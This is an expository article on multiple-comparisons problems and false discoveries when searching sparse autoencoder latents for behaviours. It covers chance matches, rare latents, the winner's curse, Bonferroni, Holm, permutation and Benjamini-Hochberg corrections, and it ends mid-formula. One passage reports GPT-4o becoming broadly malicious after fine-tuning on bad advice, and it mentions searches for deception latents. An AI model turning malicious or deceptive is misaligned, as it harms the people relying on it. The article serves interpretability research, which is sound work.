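# Multiple comparisons and false discoveries in searches of sparse autoencoder latents

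## How researchers search a dictionary of latents

A large language model is a neural network that converts text into numbers, transforms those numbers through a stack of layers, and predicts more text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers its layers produce. One of their common tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second, shallow network that breaks those numbers down into thousands or millions of components called *latents*, or features in many papers. To find the internal basis of a behaviour such as flattery, deception or step-by-step reasoning, researchers search for latents that become active when the behaviour occurs.

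Researchers already use such searches in practice. In the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety testing, Anthropic lists sparse autoencoder features among its "practical tools for investigating model behavior". But a search over so many candidates turns up some latents that have little to do with the behaviour. Some match it by chance, and others match something that accompanies it. A *false discovery* is a latent that researchers report as related to a behaviour when the claimed relation does not hold.

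### From activations to latents

A model splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it then holds a long list of numbers for every token, called *activations*. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to neural activity in a human brain, which is also hard to decode.

Studying single neurons, one number in the list at a time, often fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher learns very little from knowing that this neuron is active. One possible cause is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, that is, its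 own direction in the space of activations. This works as long as only a few of the concepts are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It takes a list of activations $\mathbf{x}$ and rewrites it as a weighted sum:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Here $F$ is the number of latents, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of latent $i$, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. The SAE's encoder computes each latent's activation by taking a weighted sum of the entries of $\mathbf{x}$, adding a constant, and setting any negative result to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by its direction and adds up the results. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of $\mathbf{x}$ and sparsity, meaning that only a few latents are active on any one token. Some SAEs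 get their sparsity from a penalty on the latent activations. Others keep the $k$ largest activations and set the rest to zero.

The full set of latents is the SAE's *dictionary*. Nothing in the training refers to deception, reasoning or any other behaviour, so each latent is identified only by a number, and researchers have to work out separately what it responds to.

Dictionaries can differ in size by a factor of a thousand. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a small public one, with 32,768 latents for a single layer of the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI searched a dictionary of 2.1 million latents for GPT-4o, with 64 active on each token, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Anthropic's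 Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 33,554,432 latents. About 65% of those were "dead", meaning that they stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. Of the remaining 12 million or so, fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

Each of these dictionaries covers one layer, so a researcher who does not know which layer matters may search all of them, which multiplies the number of candidates. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models. Each dictionary has about 16,000 latents, and the dictionaries for all 26 layers have 425,984 in total. Because activations are sparse, only about 10,700 to 31,100 of these latents changed their activation on any single example between the original input and an altered version. The number of latents that are actually candidates therefore depends on the prompts as well as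 the dictionary.

### The steps of a search

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard search in detail, with reasoning as the behaviour of interest.

The researcher first collects text in which the behaviour occurs and text in which it does not, for example step-by-step solutions and direct answers. This step introduces *confounds*, which are things other than the behaviour that accompany it in the data. Step-by-step solutions contain reasoning, but also recurring words such as "wait", "but" and "let", so a latent that responds only to "wait" can separate the two sets very well. Collecting more text of the same kind does not help, because the new solutions will also contain "wait".

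A better contrast between prompts helps filter out irrelevant latents. Templeton and colleagues sometimes started from a single prompt and looked at the latents most active on it, but these often tracked syntax, punctuation or particular words. So they moved to sets of prompts, kept the latents that were active on every one, and removed those that were also active on "negative" prompts about something else. With images, they looked for latents that responded to a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge but not to one of Taylor Swift. This filter doesn't remove confounds that are missing from the negative prompts.

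Next, the researcher runs the model on all the text and records each latent's activation on each token. A passage may have hundreds of tokens, so the researcher has to summarize these values. Ma and colleagues take the maximum over the tokens in each passage, while Wang and colleagues take the average over all tokens. This choice affects which latents score well. A latent that responds strongly to one word can score as high as one that is active throughout the passage if the researcher takes the maximum, but usually not if the researcher takes the average. The analyst makes such decisions, and a different reasonable choice may produce a different list.

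The researcher then computes a *search statistic* for every latent, the number that will determine its rank. Ma and colleagues use Cohen's $d$, the difference between a latent's mean activation on the two sets of text, divided by the pooled standard deviation. They also tried two other statistics and got consistent results. Because the researcher has only a sample of prompts, even a *null latent*, one with no association with the behaviour in the population the prompts came from, will show some difference by chance. Larger samples reduce this error, but not the error from confounds.

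Templeton and colleagues sometimes ranked latents by *attribution* rather than activation. Attribution estimates how much the model's output would change if a latent were switched off. The two rankings can differ sharply. When a prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, a latent for the Los Angeles Lakers had one of the five largest measured effects on the answer but ranked only 70th by activation. The ten latents with the largest effects included eight of the top ten by attribution but only three of the top ten by activation. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they somewhat cherry-picked this example. Still, it shows why a claim about "the latents behind a behaviour" should name the statistic used to select them.

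The researcher then sorts the dictionary by the search statistic and keeps the top latents. Ma and colleagues kept 100, and Wang and colleagues kept 1,000 out of 2.1 million. Most false discoveries due to chance arise at this step. A single null latent is unlikely to show a large difference between the two sets of text, but the largest difference among a million null latents may well be large. A rule such as "keep the top 100" also returns 100 latents even if none of them is related to the behaviour.

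To find out what the surviving latents respond to, the researcher reads the texts on which each is most active, often from a large general collection, and writes a short label. When there are too many latents to label by hand, a language model can do it, which is called *automated interpretability*. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic method. A language model compares texts on which the latent is highly active with texts on which it is not, and names the concept that the first group shares. A language model then marks which texts contain that concept, and the researcher scores the label by how well these marks agree with the latent's actual activations.

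A label can mislead even when the latent really is associated with the behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a label as a hypothesis and grades the evidence for it. The evidence is weak if it consists only of selected examples on which the latent is active, and moderate if the label predicts activation on unseen texts, both with and without the concept. Stronger evidence comes from counterexamples and near misses, and from showing that the label fits this latent better than similar ones.

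Labels also influence the search. Templeton and colleagues found that automated labels made all their search methods much more effective, because they could see at a glance what a latent seemed to represent. But an analyst with a hundred candidates can then follow up only the ones whose labels sound right. Unless the analyst records the skipped candidates, a reader cannot tell how many the analyst considered.

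Some researchers then *steer* the model by adding a latent's direction to its activations and checking whether the behaviour appears. Wang and colleagues used steering to narrow 1,000 candidates to 10. Steering provides more than correlational evidence, but it can fail to expose an earlier mistake. Ma and colleagues point out that steering with a latent for "wait" can make a model write "wait" more often, which changes its style even though the latent may have no part in its reasoning.

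### The dead salmon and the multiple-comparisons problem

Neuroscientists ran into one part of this problem earlier, the findings that arise by chance. A functional MRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, typically about 130,000 of them. The analyst tests each voxel for a change in signal during a task. Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner for *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009). They showed it photographs of people in social situations, asked it to work out what the people were feeling, and analysed the data as they would for a living subject.

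Such an analysis starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that a voxel's signal is the same during the photographs as during rest. The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is commonly misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Researchers call a result significant when its p-value falls below a threshold, traditionally 0.05. Bennett and colleagues used the stricter threshold of 0.001 and ignored clusters of fewer than three voxels. Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 were significant, and an active cluster appeared inside the salmon's brain cavity.

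With a threshold of 0.001, an analyst should expect one false positive in every thousand tests of a true null hypothesis, or about eight in 8,064 tests. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be $1 - 0.999^{8064}$, which is more than 99.9%. An error rate that is tolerable for one test makes errors almost certain over thousands, which is known as the *multiple-comparisons problem*. Voxels are not independent, because neighbouring ones have similar signals and the analysis smooths them further. False positives therefore tend to form clumps that look like a small active region.

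Bennett and colleagues then corrected for the number of tests in two ways. First they limited the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. Then they limited the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the reported results. No voxel was significant with either correction, even when they relaxed the limit to 25%.

The corrections were standard by then, and every major software package for brain imaging included them, but many researchers didn't use them. In a longer journal version of the salmon study, Bennett, Baird and colleagues counted how many of the relevant papers from 2008 had applied one. The share was 74% in *NeuroImage* and between 60% and about 75% in four other journals. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 researchers had applied a correction. Many who skipped it relied instead on a fairly strict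 threshold and a minimum cluster size. Simulations had already shown that one such combination, a threshold of 0.005 with clusters of at least ten voxels, almost always gives a false positive in pure noise.

The same problem arises in SAE searches, but it is harder to see because researchers can rank latents without computing a p-value. Enkhbayar describes a researcher who searches 32,000 latents and finds hundreds that seem to go with positive or negative sentiment. Without a correction, most of these may be false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a small demonstration with BERT, an older language model, using random weights so that the model had learned nothing. Some components of its activations still correlated with the sentiment of 300 sentences from the film site IMDb, with p-values below 0.05. According to the paper, the correction was left out on purpose, and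 these correlations are not expected to survive one.

A dead fish can't respond to photographs, so any response the scan detected had to be noise. The analogy to language models is limited because a trained model has a lot of real structure. The latent for "wait" would pass any correction for multiple comparisons, since its association with step-by-step solutions is real and would show up again in new ones. The researcher's mistake is calling it a reasoning latent, which adjusting the p-value can't fix.

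### Open-ended searches and targeted tests

The risk that a result is due to chance also depends on the researcher's question. In an *open-ended search*, the researcher asks which latents go with a given behaviour and ranks them to find out. Wang and colleagues used a ranking to look for what had changed inside GPT-4o after training on bad advice made it broadly malicious, and it led them to a latent they named "toxic persona". In a *targeted test*, the researcher names a concept first and asks whether it has a latent that behaves in a specific way, such as activating on reasoning but not on text that only sounds like reasoning.

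Peng and colleagues make much the same distinction. They argue that the concept is an input in some tasks, such as checking whether a text mentions dogs, and an output in others, such as finding which concepts predict how many readers will click on a headline. An output concept can be a familiar one, since a researcher can understand surprise as an emotion without knowing beforehand that it predicts clicks.

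In an open-ended search, every latent in the dictionary is a candidate, and the researcher writes the label after seeing the data. In a targeted test, the researcher can decide beforehand what would count as failure. Ma and colleagues set three requirements for a genuine reasoning latent. It must activate reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It must not activate on other text just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore". Its activation must stay stable when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

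A researcher who names a concept in advance may still have to search for its latent. Ma and colleagues ranked the whole dictionary to get their 100 candidates. In a steering benchmark that Peng and colleagues discuss, the experimenters chose whichever latent best predicted the concept. Because these targeted tests include a search, they need as much protection against chance as open-ended ones. Researchers avoid the problem only if they fix the latent beforehand, for instance by taking it from an earlier study.

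Peng and colleagues think SAEs are most valuable for open-ended work. They concede that simpler methods often work better for known concepts. In one evaluation with 113 text-classification tasks, classifiers using SAE latents did no better than those using the model's activations directly. But these simpler methods are poorly suited to listing concepts the researcher has not thought of, and a dictionary provides such a list ready-made. If they are right, SAEs are most useful in the kind of work that involves the most comparisons.

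## How many latents match a behaviour by chance

A search statistic computed from a sample of prompts always contains some error, and ranking the latents in a dictionary by that statistic favours those whose scores the error happened to raise. The size of this effect depends on the number of latents, the number of prompts and how often each latent is active, so a researcher can work it out before running the search.

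### The expected number of matches

Suppose a researcher calculates a p-value for every latent and keeps those below a threshold $\alpha$. Each null latent passes with probability $\alpha$, so $m_0$ null latents produce on average

$$E[\text{chance matches}] = m_0\,\alpha$$

Testing a million null latents at a threshold of 0.001 gives 1,000 chance matches on average. The small Pythia-70M dictionary has 32,768 latents, so if all of them are null, it gives about 33 chance matches at that threshold and about 1,600 at the traditional threshold of 0.05. These averages hold even if the latents are not independent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

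Collecting more prompts doesn't reduce the number of chance matches. At a threshold of p < 0.001, an average of one null latent in 1,000 passes whatever the sample size. But a larger sample lowers the correlation needed to pass, from about 0.32 with 100 prompts to 0.03 with 10,000. Chance matches therefore become weaker as the sample grows, which makes strong real associations easier to distinguish from them.

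### The strongest chance match

Many searches keep the top-ranked latents without applying a threshold. The relevant number is then the highest score among the null latents.

Over $n$ prompts, the correlation between a null latent and the behaviour varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Multiplying the correlation by $\sqrt{n}$ gives a *z-score*, which for a null latent roughly follows the standard normal distribution. The probability of a z-score above some high value $z$ falls approximately as $e^{-z^2/2}$. Among $m$ independent null latents, the largest z-score should lie near the value that only one of them is expected to exceed:

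$$m\,e^{-z^2/2} \approx 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad z_{\max} \approx \sqrt{2\ln m}, \qquad r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

Fan, Guo and Hao (2010), in *Variance Estimation Using Refitted Cross-validation in Ultrahigh Dimensional Regression*, derive this as the limit for large samples. For a million latents it gives a correlation of 0.53 with 100 prompts and 0.17 with 1,000. Both figures are a little high, because the formula leaves out a factor in the normal tail. For a more exact answer, Fan and colleagues convert each correlation $r$ to

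$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

which follows Student's t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom when the data are normal. A correlation of 0.46 over 100 prompts gives $t = 5.13$, and a null latent exceeds that about 7 times in 10 million. A million null latents should therefore include 0.7 of them on average, and the probability of at least one is about 50%. So 0.46 is a typical value for the best null latent. The same calculation with 1,000 prompts gives 0.15.

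The table shows the typical strongest positive correlation when every latent is null.

| Independent latents | 20 prompts | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 4,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 33,554,432 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

The number of prompts matters far more than the size of the dictionary. Keeping the best null latent below a correlation $r$ takes about $2\ln m / r^2$ prompts, which grows only with the logarithm of the dictionary size $m$. This is because each extra prompt multiplies the number of null latents above $r$ by a constant factor smaller than one. For $r = 0.3$, about 15 extra prompts halve that number, which offsets the effect of doubling the dictionary. The largest dictionary in the table has 1,024 times as many latents as the smallest, but needs only two thirds more prompts, roughly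 390 instead of 230.

In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) rank latents by how well their activation correlates with success on a task, then steer the model with the top-ranked ones. For the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, they search 26 layers of about 16,000 latents each. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the best latent has a correlation of 0.40 with correct answers over 4,000 questions. The best null latent would reach only about 0.07, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But Cho and colleagues put the minimum viable sample at 100, and with 100 questions the best null latent would reach about 0.45 and could easily rank above the same MMLU latent.

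A small sample is enough to tell a real association from a chance one when the association is strong. Cho and colleagues selected latents using only 108 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The best latent in each of 25 layers of Gemma 2 had a correlation with refusal between 0.69 and 0.78, well above the value of about 0.43 expected by chance.

Combining latents further raises the highest correlation expected by chance. In a simulation with 60 observations and 6,400 variables, Fan, Han and Liu (2013), in *Challenges of Big Data Analysis*, found that the best combination of four irrelevant variables could be practically indistinguishable from an unrelated variable. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, show that for $m$ independent variables and $n$ observations, $n$ times the squared correlation of the best combination of $s$ variables is distributed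 approximately like the sum of the $s$ largest of $m$ squared normal values. With a million null latents and 1,000 prompts, the best combination of ten latents can reach a correlation above 0.4, compared with 0.15 for the best single latent. A classifier built from the top ten latents therefore has to beat a much higher chance baseline than a single latent does.

### Latents that are rarely active

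The table assumes that each latent is active on a good share of the prompts, but most latents are active very rarely. In the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, the average live latent was active on fewer than one token in 39,000. For such a latent, the normal distribution is a poor approximation, and counting the possible outcomes directly is better.

Take 10 prompts that show the behaviour and 10 that don't, and a null latent that is active on 5 of the 20. Every set of 5 prompts is equally likely, so the probability that all 5 show the behaviour is

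$$\frac{\binom{10}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}} = \frac{252}{15{,}504} \approx 1.6\%$$

Suppose a behaviour is present in 10 of 20 prompts (the positive ones), and null latents activate independently of it. Among 100,000 null latents that are each active on exactly 5 of the 20 prompts, about 1,600 would be active only on positive prompts. Each would look like a detector that misses half the cases but has no false positives. Perfect detectors can also arise by chance. A null latent active on exactly 10 prompts has a 1 in 184,756 chance of picking out all the positive ones, so a million such latents would include about five perfect detectors.

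Adding prompts on which the latent stays silent doesn't help. If the sample is large and half of it is positive, each activation is like a coin toss that lands on a positive prompt half the time. The probability that $k$ activations all land on positive prompts is then close to $2^{-k}$. For five activations that is 3.1%, which is worse than the 1.6% in the small sample. To keep the expected number of perfect-looking null latents in a million below 0.05, $k$ must satisfy

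$$10^6 \times 2^{-k} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \ge 24.3$$

The latent needs 25 activations, all on positive prompts, regardless of how many prompts leave it inactive. Doubling the dictionary size adds just one activation to this requirement, the same logarithmic growth as before. But collecting 25 activations can take many prompts, about 2,500 for a latent active on 1% of them. If positive prompts are rarer, each activation on a positive prompt is stronger evidence. When they make up a tenth of the sample, the probability that $k$ activations all fall on positive prompts by chance is $10^{-k}$, and 8 activations are enough.

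Cho and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B probably include chance matches. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the model answered fewer than 1% correctly. In nine of the 31 layers, the best latent's correlation with a correct answer was exactly 0.377. These latents' automated labels include volcanic activity, artificial intelligence, the concept of "home", and public methods in programming.

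The repeated value has a simple explanation. If a latent is active on a single question, and the model happened to answer that question correctly, the correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{n-K}{K(n-1)}}$$

where $K$ is the number of correct answers among $n$ questions. How strongly the latent was active makes no difference. Seven correct answers among about 1,200 questions, which is roughly the share of SimpleQA that the method sets aside for selection, give 0.377. A null latent active on only one question has a 0.6% chance of reaching that score, so a layer with 1,000 such latents should contain about six. By the normal approximation, the best of 32,768 null latents would reach only about 0.12 on this many questions, and 0.377 would look overwhelming. Steering with the best latent from every layer left the model's accuracy unchanged at 0.43%.

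A latent can affect a behaviour even when the evidence for it is weak. Llama 3.1 refused only 0.71% of the HarmBench requests. At that rate, the 108 prompts used for selection would include about one refusal, far too few to separate real latents from null ones. Steering with the selected latents still raised the refusal rate to 17.9%.

### How many separate candidates a dictionary contains

The calculations of the strongest match treat the latents as independent, but some latents are near-duplicates, and latents in neighbouring layers often respond to the same thing. Three of the top SimpleQA latents for Llama 3.1, in layers 13, 15 and 16, have labels about biological families and correlations of 0.387, 0.386 and 0.417. All three may well be responding to the same question about a plant or animal.

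Suppose a million latents consisted of 100,000 groups of ten identical copies. The expected number of chance matches at a threshold of 0.001 would still be 1,000, but they would fall in about 100 groups of ten. The total would vary more from one search to the next, and an analyst could mistake ten copies of one chance match for ten separate pieces of evidence. The strongest chance match would typically be as strong as the strongest among 100,000 independent latents.

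Geneticists face the same issue when they test many positions in the genome, since people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. They estimate an *effective number of tests*, the number of independent tests that would carry the same risk of a false positive. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* gives several formulas, including

$$m_{\text{eff}} = 1 + (m-1)\left(1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\lambda)}{m}\right)$$

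Here the $\lambda$ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of the $m$ variables, which measure how much of the variation lies along each of $m$ independent directions. If the variables are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1, their variance is zero, and the effective number is $m$. If the variables are all identical, one eigenvalue is $m$, the rest are zero, and the effective number is 1. *Exome-wide association analysis reveals novel coding sequence variants associated with lipid traits* tested genetic variants against four related blood lipid traits. Its 262,684 tests counted as 185,719 independent ones, the product of an effective 54,463 variants and 3.41 traits. Searching one dictionary for several related behaviours multiplies the number of tests in the same way.

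A reduction of this size hardly affects the strongest match, which depends on the logarithm of the number of latents. Even much larger reductions have only a modest effect. With 100 prompts, going from a million independent latents to 200,000 lowers the best null correlation from 0.46 to 0.43, and going to 10,000 lowers it to 0.37. In simulations with 1,000 variables, Fan, Shao and Zhou gave half of them correlations of 0.8 with one another and found that this didn't very strongly affect the distribution of the maximum correlation.

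The eigenvalue formulas are also impractical for large dictionaries. In *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies*, Xu, Tachmazidou and colleagues (2014) found the computation difficult beyond about 2,000 tests. They instead simulated 1,000 sets of outcomes unrelated to the genetic data, ran all the tests on each set, and recorded each set's smallest p-value. The 5th percentile of these minima is the threshold for a 5% risk of any false positive, and it automatically accounts for correlations between tests.

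The equivalent for a dictionary is to shuffle the behaviour labels among the prompts and repeat the search. Cho and colleagues report one such run on MMLU. The best correlation was 0.038 in one layer, and no latent in the other layers passed their threshold. The best latents had correlations of 0.12 to 0.40 with the real labels. For 16,384 independent latents and 4,000 prompts, the formula predicts a best chance correlation of about 0.06 per layer. The shuffled result may be lower because the method reads activations at a single answer token on MMLU, where many latents may never be active.

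Dead latents can't match anything, so they don't count as candidates. In the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 2% of latents were dead in the smallest, which had 1 million, 35% in the next and 65% in the largest. The largest is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about 11 times as many live latents. A researcher can also drop latents that are active on too few of the prompts to reach a convincing score, as long as the rule ignores which prompts are positive. Dropping latents because they respond to the wrong prompts is part of the search, so those latents still count as candidates.

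### Tokens and templates are not independent prompts

The sample size $n$ in these formulas is the number of independent observations, which can be much smaller than the number of rows in the data. Consider 20 passages of 500 tokens each, where the behaviour label applies to a whole passage. The data has 10,000 tokens, but a latent for cooking will be active on many tokens of a passage about food and on none in the others. If $\rho$ is the correlation between a latent's activations on two tokens of the same passage, and each passage has $L$ tokens, the effective sample size is about

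$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (L-1)\rho}$$

where $N$ is the total number of tokens. With $\rho = 0.1$, the 10,000 tokens are worth about 196 independent ones. A correlation of 0.05 then has a z-score of 0.7, which is unremarkable. An analyst who treats the tokens as independent calculates a z-score of 5 and a p-value below one in a million. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the effective sample size falls to 20, the number of passages. Summarizing each passage with one number, as Ma and colleagues and Wang and colleagues do, avoids this mistake.

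Templates cause a similar problem. A researcher can generate 1,000 prompts by filling in ten sentence patterns with different names, but a latent that responds to the pattern has only ten independent chances to match the behaviour. The filled-in words can also dominate the statistic. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used prompts such as "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which the model completes with the name of a language. They divided the prompts by task, correct answer and length in tokens, and analysed each group separately. When they pooled the groups for a task, differences in answer and length typically accounted for most of the relationship between a latent and the model's output. Dividing the prompts removed this effect but left small samples, with at most eleven of the 1,755 evaluation prompts in each group.

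### The winner's curse

The measured effect of the top-ranked latent is usually larger than its true effect, because chance in the sample helped it reach the top. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize the most. In the extreme case, every latent is null and has a true correlation of zero with the behaviour. With a million such latents and 100 prompts, the highest measured correlation is still about 0.46, so that latent seems to explain 21% of the variance in the behaviour (0.46 squared).

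With too few prompts, a search can also miss a latent that is really related to the behaviour, or exaggerate its correlation. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3. On 100 prompts, the measured correlation has to be above about 0.46 to exceed that of every null latent, which happens in only about 3% of samples. In those samples it averages about 0.49, so a published value would be more than 50% too high. With 1,000 prompts, the highest correlation among the null latents is only 0.15, so the real latent's correlation is almost always higher and the exaggeration nearly disappears.

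Chance correlations can also push real but weak latents out of the list. In an example from Fan and colleagues' 2010 paper, an outcome depends strongly on one variable and weakly on another, plus noise. If an irrelevant variable happens to have a correlation of 0.5 with the noise, a selection method may choose it ahead of the weakly related variable. Their remedy is to choose variables on one half of the data and estimate effects on the other, where the chance correlation is absent.

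Unstable selection may also make the final results vary. When Cho and colleagues steered Gemma 2 using five random splits of the data, its refusal rate on HarmBench had a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points across the splits. The standard deviation was below one point on every task with 4,000 samples. Each HarmBench split also changed the test prompts, so selection explains only part of the difference.

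### Why most uncorrected matches are false

How likely a match is to be real depends on how many related latents the dictionary contains, as well as on the threshold. If $m_1$ latents are really associated with the behaviour and the test detects each with probability $w$, its *power*, then the share of matches that are false is about

$$\frac{m_0\,\alpha}{m_0\,\alpha + m_1\,w}$$

Suppose 100 latents in a million are related to the behaviour, and the test detects 80% of them. At a threshold of 0.001, it returns 80 real matches and about 1,000 false ones, so 93% of the matches are false. At 0.05, it returns about 50,000 false matches, and more than 99% are false. If 1,000 latents were related instead of 100, 56% of the matches at the 0.001 threshold would still be false. With 100 related latents, reducing the share of false matches to 10% would require a threshold of about 0.000009 and enough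 prompts to still detect 80% of the related latents.

The share of related latents varies with the behaviour and with how the researcher picks candidates. Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active of Pythia-70M's 32,768 latents for a link with sentiment in film reviews, and selected 129 of them with a method that aims for at most 10% false discoveries. If a quarter of the candidates are related, only about 16% of matches are false at a threshold of 0.05 and a power of 80%. But sentiment is a broad property that affects much of a review's wording, and testing only the most active latents leaves out rare ones. In a search across a whole dictionary for a specific behaviour such as deception, the share of related latents is probably much lower.

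Genetics has faced the same problem. Early studies found few reproducible links between genes and traits, which Xu and colleagues attribute partly to lenient significance thresholds. Geneticists then adopted a threshold of $5 \times 10^{-8}$, which is 0.05 divided by a million, the approximate number of independent common variants in the genome. A very high proportion of the associations that pass this threshold have held up in later studies.

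## Statistical corrections for testing many latents

A correction for multiple comparisons requires stronger evidence for each latent as the number of tested latents grows. The procedures differ mainly in which error they limit and how they handle latents that respond to the same thing. Statisticians developed all of them for other fields, and two recent papers adapt newer ones to sparse autoencoders.

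### Bonferroni and Holm

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the tolerated error rate $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$. The researcher computes a p-value for each latent and reports the latents with p-values at or below $\alpha/m$. For a million latents and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is $5 \times 10^{-8}$.

Each null latent passes with a probability of at most $\alpha/m$, and the probability that at least one passes cannot exceed the sum of these probabilities. With $m_0$ null latents,

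$$P(\text{at least one false positive}) \le m_0 \cdot \frac{\alpha}{m} \le \alpha$$

Bonferroni therefore keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. This holds for any dependence between latents, because the sum is an upper limit even when several latents tend to pass together.

Correcting for many tests makes the researcher miss more of the latents that are related to the behaviour. With 100 prompts, a latent's measured correlation with the behaviour must be at least about 0.50 to pass the threshold for a million latents. A latent with a true correlation of 0.3 passes in only about 1% of such samples. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 400 prompts, compared with about 70 if it is the only latent tested.

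The *Holm* procedure has the same guarantee and finds at least as many latents. It compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In a large dictionary, the changing threshold makes almost no difference. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) applied Holm to 24,576 latents of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to find latents that differ between prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. 146 latents passed, and the threshold for the 147th was still about 2 in a million. They preferred Holm to a more lenient correction because they planned to read the label of every significant latent, so each one had to be trustworthy by itself.

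With enough data, a minimum effect size can be stricter than a correction for multiple comparisons. Ma and colleagues required a Bonferroni-corrected p-value of at most 0.01 for their reasoning latents. They also required that a random reasoning text activate the latent more than a random non-reasoning text at least 60% of the time, with ties counted as half. With 1,000 texts of each kind, the 60% requirement already implies a p-value of about $10^{-14}$, so the correction excluded no additional latents.

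Bonferroni also requires very small p-values to be accurate, and the usual formulas are badly wrong for rarely active latents. In Cho and colleagues' SimpleQA search, a standard t-test would give a p-value below $10^{-30}$ to a latent active on a single, correctly answered question. This passes any Bonferroni threshold, although the true probability of such a match is about 0.6%. In *False discovery rate control with e-values*, Wang and Ramdas (2020) describe a similar problem in genetics, where p-values as small as $10^{-20}$ often indicate that the statistical model does not quite fit the data.

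### Shuffling the labels

A *permutation test* estimates from the data how high the best score would be by chance, so it doesn't need a formula for the p-value. The researcher records every latent's activation on every prompt and then follows these steps:

1. Compute the search statistic for every latent with the real behaviour labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the prompts, leaving the activations as they are.
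3. Recompute the statistic for every latent and record only the highest value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 1,000 times.
5. Find the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed, and report the latents whose real score is above it.

Shuffling breaks any link between the labels and the activations, so each recorded maximum is the best score from a search in which every latent is null. If the prompts are independent and no latent is related to the behaviour, the probability of reporting any latent is about 5%. When some latents are related, the probability of any false positive among the rest is still at most about 5%, provided that the unrelated latents as a group are independent of the labels.

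The shuffle keeps each prompt's activations together, so near-duplicate latents stay near-duplicates and the threshold accounts for them. Bonferroni counts every copy as a separate test, which makes its threshold slightly stricter. With 100 prompts and a million latents in groups of ten identical copies, the required correlation is about 0.47 with shuffling and 0.50 with Bonferroni.

The test also takes little compute, because the researcher runs the model only once and reuses the stored activations. A thousand shuffles are enough because each one covers the whole dictionary. Computing a separate p-value for each latent and then applying Bonferroni would take about 20 million shuffles, since $B$ shuffles cannot give a p-value below $1/(B+1)$.

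The shuffle must preserve the structure of the data, so if a label applies to a whole passage, the researcher must shuffle passages rather than tokens. Rarely active latents can also push the threshold too high for common ones. In the SimpleQA search, nearly every shuffle would give some single-question latent a score of 0.377 or more. A threshold that excludes these chance matches would also exclude a commonly active latent with a real correlation of 0.2. Recording the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the highest score, as Xu and colleagues did in genetics, puts common and rare latents on the same scale, as long as the p-values are accurate for rare ones.

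### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Bonferroni, Holm and the permutation test all try to avoid even one false positive. A researcher who plans to follow up a list of candidates may accept some, as long as most of the list is real. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* limits the false discovery rate (FDR) to a chosen level $q$. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$, finds the largest $k$ for which

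$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

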